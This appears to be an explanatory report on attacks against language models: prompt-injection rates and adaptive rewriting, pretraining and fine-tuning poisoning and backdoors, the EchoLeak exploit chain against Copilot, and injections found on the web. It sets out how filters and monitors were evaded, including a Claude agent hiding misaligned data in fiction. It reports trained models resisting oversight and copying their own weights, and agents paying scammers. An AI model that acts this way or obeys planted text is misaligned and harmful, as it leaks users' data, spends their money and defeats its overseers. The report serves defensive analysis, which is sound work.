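All the successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 56.87% came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when Anthropic's filter for hacking requests flags a task. This happened in about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The 56.87% is still the relevant figure for anyone using Fable 5.1 with that filter and no other protection, because the older model would answer their flagged requests too. By contrast, some attacks on Opus 5 and Fable 5 succeeded even when those models answered themselves.

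Anthropic regards the stronger Shade test as very permissive to the attacker, since the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios used to score it. A real attacker wouldn't have those scenarios, but one who knows which coding agent a company uses could practise on a similar set-up, so the test isn't far-fetched. The extra detectors reduced the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 to 12.80%, although at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

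These figures go out of date within months, sometimes without any change to the model. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%. Between the two dates, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun testing with its misuse filters on. The July article also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In September, on a different set of 110 scenarios, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, but 2.09% of attempts succeeded without them.

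The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are older still. Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What repetition adds

A low rate per attempt offers little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

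At Opus 4.5's Arena rate of 0.5%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.995^{100}$). With 139 attempts, the chance would be about 50%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and several published tests show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for especially strong attacks on Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that works through a graphical interface. The other rows below come from the September system card.

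| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, fixed benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 5, coding, earlier Shade | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, earlier Shade | 0.30% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

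In every row the attacker did worse than the formula predicts. The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent never fails in nine scenarios out of ten and fails 5% of the time in the tenth. Its average rate is 0.5%, but 100 attempts at each scenario would break only about 10% of the scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the other nine. In general, if scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$ and the average of these is $\bar p$, then

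$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

where $m$ is the number of scenarios. The two sides are equal for repeated attempts only if every scenario is equally easy. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Opus 5 failed five times in 2,800 attempts, and all five failures were in one scenario out of 14. If failures had been equally likely everywhere, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 38,000.

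An average rate can hide a task on which an agent fails repeatedly. A company that uses an agent for one job, such as comparing suppliers, needs the rate for that job, which could be well above or below the published average.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can learn from earlier attempts. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks after each attempt whether the agent obeyed, partly obeyed, spotted the attack or ignored it. A language model then rewrites the planted text using the full history of earlier attempts. On the InjectAgent benchmark, the standard attack texts succeeded at most 3.6% of the time against four models: GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. With rewriting, they succeeded 33% to 90% of the time. Gains were smaller on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, where success rates rose from 12–33% to 18–48%.

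The program also started with better texts, using disguises drawn from the Arena. Chen and colleagues measured the two effects separately for attacks meant to make Qwen3.5-27B take a harmful action. The standard texts never worked without rewriting, and rewriting them raised the success rate to 18%. The better starting texts succeeded 24% of the time without rewriting and 67% with it. The full version of the program needed fewer than three rewrites per target on average. When an attacker learns this quickly, the success rate on the first attempt is a poor guide to the rate on the fifth.

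Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each further attempt raises the chance of detection. An attacker can avoid some of that risk by practising elsewhere. The packaging supplier could buy access to the same model, set up its own purchasing assistant, test different wordings on made-up quotations, and send the supermarket chain only the version that worked.

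Once an attacker finds a wording that works, the average success rate no longer applies to it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Suppose an attacker sends a text to 1,000 inboxes, each read by an AI assistant. At a 0.5% success rate, the attacker could expect five successes. If the text worked half the time, the attacker could expect 500, though probably fewer in practice, because the reruns repeated the same scenario and real inboxes differ.

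## How does corrupted training data change a model, and how little is enough?

Unlike an injected instruction, poisoned training data changes the model's parameters, so its effect remains after someone deletes the data.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example requests with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows, making responses that earn high scores more likely. An attacker can poison any stage, but an outsider with a website mostly reaches pretraining.

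### How a trigger becomes attached to a behaviour

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce its average loss on the training text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each update raises that probability slightly.

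Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which an odd string of characters, the trigger, always comes just before nonsense. The model can lower its loss on these documents by predicting nonsense after the trigger. No other document contains the trigger, so nothing else in the data contradicts that prediction. Learning it also barely raises the model's loss on other text, because billions of ordinary sentences still train the model to write ordinary text when the trigger is absent. The finished model will therefore appear normal in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

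### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues built this backdoor into models they pretrained from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

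The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest processed 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each set-up, 72 in total.

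The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means each token was about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Charts published by Anthropic show that the smallest model was nevertheless the least affected. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other three.

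Souly and colleagues then tried another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same update, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

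The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking string.

### Why a fixed number matters

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, it would be about six million documents. On that assumption, larger models are safer because nobody can write enough poisoned documents. But if 250 documents are enough for a model of any size, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while developers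 collect data from more and more websites.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably helps too, because the attacker still writes everything that follows it, however large the corpus grows. The packaging supplier would have a harder time using its own name as the trigger, because genuine trade articles also contain that name and would dilute the effect of the planted ones. The gibberish experiments used an artificial tag, so they don't show how many documents an attack would need if its trigger were a common name.

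They also do not show whether the number stays fixed for more useful attacks. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or get round safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Theorists have not settled on a single rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives growth rates that differ between regimes, and cites other recent work in which the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned.

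An attacker's main difficulty may be getting any chosen page into the training set, rather than producing enough poisoned documents. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page was included could simply make that page longer.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues did not put their backdoored models through post-training, so they could not say whether a finished assistant would still respond to the trigger. They did continue pretraining some of the German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more updates. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

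*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors from pretraining through post-training in models that turn requests into command-line instructions. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived subsequent clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any one of 32 responses to a triggered prompt contained the attacker's command. Documents that stated the planted behaviour worked much better than documents that demonstrated it. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and they performed like unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks.

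So a pretraining backdoor can reach a working agent, but this experiment poisoned a fixed share of the data, far more than 0.00016%. Nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can plant a backdoor that survives full post-training in a large model. The attack got stronger with model size, which is a reason not to assume that today's much larger models are immune. Earlier work summarised in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that effects survived fine-tuning and preference training at shares as low as 0.01% to 0.1%.

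Backdoors survive clean training because it mostly corrects behaviour that appears during that training. If a model misbehaves on ordinary requests, clean examples correct it directly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026) reports that a few hundred harmless examples repaired a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned (acting against its developers' intentions in many areas). A backdoored model already answers clean examples well, so training on them does little to change how it responds to the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Anthropic trained models to behave maliciously in secret, and safety training failed to remove the deception.

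Clean training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then applied ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) with untampered data and scoring. Because the attacker's tool always returned correct answers, calling it earned a higher score than the model's own attempts, so RL trained the models to call it more often. The attack's success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and between 13% and 30% on a separate evaluation.

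The tool's responses during RL could also make the model prefer particular brands, and these preferences persisted in use even when the model called no tool. This is closer to what the packaging supplier wants than gibberish is, but it is harder to arrange, since the supplier must both poison the fine-tuning data and have its tool available to the model during training. A developer could block this attack by restricting which tools the model can call during training.

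### Checking where data came from

Developers can try to keep poisoned data out by checking where their training data comes from. *The 'Sure' Trap* mentions two cheap ways to poison widely used web data. In a "split-view" attack, the attacker buys a domain listed in the dataset and replaces its pages before developers download them. In "frontrunning", the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, so the bad edit enters the dataset even if volunteers remove it soon afterwards.

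Keeping a digital fingerprint of each listed page defeats the split-view attack, because a replaced page no longer matches its fingerprint. It doesn't help with a page that was bad from the start, or with an edit that happened to be live during the copy. Delaying the copy until volunteers have reviewed recent edits would help with such edits. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset, or about 1,700 times the share that was enough for their largest model. Fingerprints are also of little use if the supplier publishes 250 articles under its own name, since the articles really do come from the supplier.

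### Filtering the data

Developers also use language models to screen training data for harmful content. To test such a screen, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model write fine-tuning data intended to make a small research model misaligned while getting past a monitor based on those in Anthropic's production process. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

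Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that the agent produced nine such datasets. One contained stories about natural beekeeping in which human intervention was an intrusion. A model trained on it called human oversight of AI a "surveillance device on cognition". Another dataset consisted of monologues by workers who secretly controlled small details of the systems they ran. Models trained on it drafted themselves exemptions from compliance rules and, in a few tests, tried to copy their own parameters. Voss reports similar results with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

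The monitor judged examples one at a time. According to Voss, a dataset passed if it had fewer than 100 problematic examples or if they made up less than 10% of the total. Without some tolerance, a few false alarms would block every large dataset. But a percentage limit is poorly suited to stopping an attack that needs only a fixed number of examples. Under the 10% rule, a set of 10,000 examples could pass with 999 flagged, several times the number of documents that backdoored Souly and colleagues' models. Lowering the threshold would deal with obvious poison but not with stories that the monitor classifies as harmless.

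The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against the monitor. An outside poisoner would not normally have that access, and Anthropic has kept the monitor's prompt private. The monitor is also one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. Even so, the experiment shows that passing this kind of screen is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. Claude wrote whole fine-tuning datasets, whereas a web poisoner contributes a tiny part of a corpus, so we can infer little from the result about how easily similar stories would work in pretraining.

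Training examples that are each acceptable can still teach a model to behave badly. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used training examples in which sharing data was appropriate, such as passing open-source code to other researchers, and removed any that a model judged misaligned. It then tested cases where sharing is wrong, such as sharing the personal data of an app's users. A model trained this way may learn to share data without learning when sharing is appropriate, and a filter that checks each example separately would miss the problem because no single example is bad.

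### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that in some settings, mixing suspicious data with plenty of clean data strengthens the suspicious data's effect. They instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

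The researchers next added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for users who gave no name. The new model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates still produced no German, so longer training did not explain the result. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned. It disappeared when all or none were poisoned.

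Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can't tell which of the two goes with German. The task dominates the input, and training attributes the German to it. An ordinary conversation about something else then shows no effect. Clean examples contain the same task without the name and without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In the regression model, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when someone mentions the trigger is

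$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists changing the weight on the task and on the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx 3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated ($q=0$), $L$ stays at 3% however much of it there is.

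The researchers chose those constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so getting a result close to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model. Other experiments do support the explanation. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect, as did replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 poisoned ones.

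The effect appeared in quite different settings, too.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names of birds | The name Michael | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Tasks where the assistant games the grading | An instruction to pass the grading script | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
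| Images of digits with wrong labels | A white patch in the corner | Other patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row matters most for safety, although the rise to 15.7% is much smaller than the changes in the other rows. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same instruction, so a developer who tested the poisoned data by itself would have seen almost nothing wrong. The language-model experiments used only two small models and only fine-tuning, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining. If it occurs there, the clean contrasting examples may already be present, since a web corpus contains a huge variety of ordinary text.

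These findings are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made little difference to an attack that already worked. Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment in which replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with clean data nearly eliminated the effect. A developer therefore can't tell in advance whether dilution will weaken a given poison, strengthen it or do nothing, and has to test the model trained on the full mixture rather than only testing a suspicious batch separately. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark one source of data, such as a distinctive template or tag, before mixing. They have not tested this, but it follows from their finding that a model can't learn the backdoor without a trigger.

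### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A developer can also examine the model after training. Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. But the defender still has to know what to look for. Random guessing won't find a trigger made of three arbitrary tokens, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows $8\times10^{15}$ such strings. A million random tests would have about one chance in eight billion of including the right one.

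Some backdoors respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which makes them easier to find. In Clarke and colleagues' misalignment test, an instruction similar to the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. Other backdoors are more exact. In Souly and colleagues' tests, inputs close to the trigger mostly left behaviour normal. *Emergent Misalignment* describes models that became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code when a trigger was present, but testers saw no sign of the misalignment without the trigger.

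Automated inspection has not worked well on the subtler attacks. Lai and colleagues found that standard guard models did not flag their poisoning. Language-model auditors reached a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of only 4.5%, even after repeated improvements to their instructions, so each correct alarm came with about 21 false ones. Reviewers could check that many alarms in a small dataset, but not in one with millions of examples.

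Audits work better when the hidden behaviour is blatant. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks could catch models trained to sabotage the company, but said the study's main limitation was that the sabotage was overt. The digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that people had to read the transcripts because automated agents alone missed subtler sabotage.

Other methods examine the model's internal activity or train it to report on itself. In 2024 Anthropic showed that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of its sleeper-agent models could detect when they were about to misbehave. In April 2026 it introduced an add-on that trains a model to describe behaviours it picked up in fine-tuning. Researchers developed these methods on models with backdoors they had planted themselves, so the methods may not work against behaviours chosen by an unknown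 attacker. Safety filters can also carry backdoors, and another Anthropic study from April 2026 examined what it takes for a backdoor in a poisoned filter to go undetected by testers who can only send the filter inputs.

Voss concludes from the Claude experiment that companies should test how fine-tuned models behave, as well as testing their data. The evidence supports this, particularly because Lai and colleagues' attack was nearly invisible until RL had finished. A model that passed its tests after fine-tuning would need testing again after every later training stage.

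### Poisoning compared with injection

The packaging supplier can test an injection within minutes on its own copy of a purchasing assistant and rewrite whatever fails. If it poisons web pages instead, it has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, which may take months. The supplier can first test the poisoned pages on small open models, as the researchers did, but it can't see the rest of the developer's data or its post-training. If the attempt fails, the supplier can't tell whether the developer never collected the pages, filtered them out or trained the effect away.

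If the attack works, however, it works in every application built on that model. Suppose poisoning has only a 1% chance of producing a biased model, but 500 buyers then use the model for 20 comparisons a day over six months, and the bias changes 30% of them. A successful attack would steer about 540,000 comparisons. The expected number is therefore 5,400, although the supplier has a 99% chance of gaining nothing. The injection in the supermarket chain's archive steered an expected 60. These figures are invented, and a 1% chance may be far too high for an outsider, but even an unlikely attack on a central model deserves attention because it could affect so many comparisons. Using several models would protect buyers less if all the models had trained on the same poisoned pages.

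The trigger limits a backdoor's reach. A backdoor that responds to a secret string has no effect until the string appears in the model's input, so the attacker must also get it there, perhaps through a quotation or a web page. The attacker can skip this step if the trigger is a phrase that buyers type themselves, such as "compostable trays". But such a phrase also appears in ordinary tests and training data, which makes the backdoor easier to discover and probably harder to plant.

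Once someone notices an injection, the chain can delete the document and any notes that an agent copied from it. Deleting the supplier's web pages would not change a model already trained on them. If the developer knows the trigger, it can train the model to respond to it normally. If the developer knows only that some rankings look wrong, it has to search for a few hundred documents among billions, or retrain on data that may still contain them. If the developer has published the model's parameters, copies that others have downloaded keep the backdoor even after the developer repairs its own.

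## What attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

Evidence of attacks outside the laboratory comes in three kinds, which news reports often mix up. Researchers have demonstrated flaws in real products, usually telling the company privately so that it could fix them, but a demonstration doesn't mean that criminals have used the attack. Researchers have also found attack text planted on websites or in links, though a model may never have acted on it. The third kind is confirmed harm, which requires evidence that a model read the text and acted on it, and that a victim lost money or data as a result.

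### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching an employee's mailbox, files and chats for material relevant to a question. An outsider without access to Copilot can still add to that material by sending the employee an email. For the attack to work, the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, only ask Copilot a question later.

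The email first had to pass a filter that Microsoft had trained to catch injected instructions. The team got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). The email never mentioned Copilot or AI.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. A short email would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that a search system would cut into chunks, each with its own vector. They repeated the instructions under headings on different office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that a question on any of these could lead Copilot to retrieve a copy. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". The team also considered changing characters at random to spread the copies out further, but it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used,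 and the headings were enough.

Once in the model's input, the instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Anyone who opened that address would send the information to the server. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter only recognised the most common way of writing them. The researchers used another standard notation, which puts the address on a separate line, so the link stayed in. At this stage the employee would still have had to click it.

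To avoid needing a click, the researchers had Copilot write an image instead of a link, because browsers fetch images automatically. Microsoft already allowed images only from approved sites, so the researchers looked for an approved Microsoft service that would fetch any address it received. SharePoint worked if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and a preview service in Microsoft Teams worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request, including the secret, to the attacker's server.

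The email also told Copilot never to mention it, so the answer didn't name its source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence that attackers used the flaw. They call EchoLeak "real-world" because Copilot is a real product. Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. The forged product reviews and comments that worked against commercial browsing and coding agents are also demonstrations against real products.

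### Attack text on the web

In 2026, several groups searched for attack text already in circulation. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on links that tamper with an assistant's memory. Three studies of web pages followed in April. Google published *AI threats in the wild*, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described live websites found by the security company Forcepoint. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran a similar search without a security company's backing, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described pages designed to get money from agents.

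| Report | Where the researchers looked | What they found | Test of whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Links in 60 days of email traffic | 50 prompts from 31 companies | No success rate |
| Google | Several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | A 32% rise in malicious injections over three months, without totals | None |
| Sewani | Live websites containing one of four phrases | 10 sites | None |
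| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, plus two services that scan the internet | 15,387 injections | 13 models summarising pages |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites | 2 campaigns | 26 models in a sandbox |

Only Khodayari and colleagues estimated how common injections are. They searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches by hand, taking similar ones in groups. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in a million. The researchers point out that neither Google's report nor Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents* gives such a figure.

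The websites' own operators had written about 81% of these injections. Many seem to have been annoyed by programs that copy their pages. Across all three sources, 8,894 injections tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 told it not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI filling in a form to include a certain word. Some 1,521 tried to promote a product, a source or a person. Only 13 tried to steal data. (Some injections had more than one aim.)

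Google's findings were similar. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to classify each match by intent, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, notes to help AI systems summarise a page properly, promotion, and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one site that sent them to a page that never finished loading. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and the researchers saw no sign that attackers were using the published research at scale. The 32% rise is hard to interpret without totals, since it could mean an increase from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

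Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different ones, in four formats. Models followed 3.9% of the injections when given the page as plain text, and 1.1% when given the HTML code showing that the text was hidden. Small models reached 8% on plain text. The HTML rate is lower partly because about a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly when the page was too long for the model. In six runs the model warned about the injection but still followed it. The models could only write summaries, so the test doesn't measure how often an injection would make an agent send money or files.

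All three studies of web pages searched for known phrases, so they are likely to miss the best attacks. Such a search would miss EchoLeak's email, which contained no command obviously meant for an AI, and the packaging supplier's invented delivery record. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. Eight in a million is therefore a minimum, and it counts only the crudest attacks.

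Sewani's report shows how a security company can make such text sound more dangerous than the evidence supports. It says that in every case an AI agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but it identifies no agent that did so and no victim. The sites are real, but the report's count of ten includes both jokes and attempted theft. One page contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Another asked for a poem about corn, a third told AI systems to include the word "cows" in every summary, and a fourth was labelled "AI funnies". The report ends by telling readers that Forcepoint's product blocks these pages.

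In all these cases the text takes effect when a model reads the page, without changing the model itself. Developers also train models on Common Crawl, so the same pages could end up in training data, but it is unclear whether they would affect the trained model. The poisoned documents that backdoored models in experiments showed the trigger followed by the unwanted behaviour, while most of these pages contain only a request.

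### Links that write to an assistant's memory

The companies in Microsoft's report wanted much the same thing as the packaging supplier. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising. Free software for making these buttons was marketed as a way to get more citations in AI answers.

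This attack falls between direct and indirect injection. The text arrives as the user's own message, but the company wrote it and the user probably never read it. It affects later answers through the assistant's memory, not through training.

Microsoft says every case involved a real business, not a hacker or scammer, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The count covers only links that appeared in emails, so it would miss a button whose link was never emailed. It also doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the text or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

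In the laboratory, assistants often saved planted preferences, so some of these links probably worked. But OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, exaggerated their scale by reporting 50 prompts from 31 companies as "over 50 companies".

### Pages that ask agents for money

The two campaigns Zscaler described look more like crime. In one, somebody built a website documenting a fake programming package and filled it with search terms to raise its ranking. A coding agent looking for help with the package would find hidden text saying it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The same claim appeared in the page's structured data, a block of labelled facts meant for search engines. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the site to ten software repositories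 that advertised similar pages.

Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had a browser and a payment tool, with no spending limit and no real money. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring a person to approve each payment would have made the agent harder to exploit.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct AI systems to rank the fake site first. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. This fits the laboratory finding that planted text is more effective when the model sees few good documents alongside it.

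These results come from a sandbox, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person, because the page showed human visitors the same payment options. If the price was set low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts, as Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media it may have been, many victims would never notice the payment.

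Another AI-generated database entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler's report doesn't show any.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

A propagandist can influence chatbots by publishing false claims where chatbots will find them, without planting commands. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that AI systems are the intended audience. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

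*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found much less of this than NewsGuard did. About 5% of the answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% cited the network, often with a warning. The citations came mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The paper concluded that a lack of reliable sources explained the problem better than manipulation did. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to their questions, because NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to promote and included leading questions.

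The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who understood retrieval would target those gaps, as the packaging supplier would target compostable trays. But the same citations would appear if the network simply published millions of articles and some happened to be the only ones on a subject, so the citations are weak evidence of intent.

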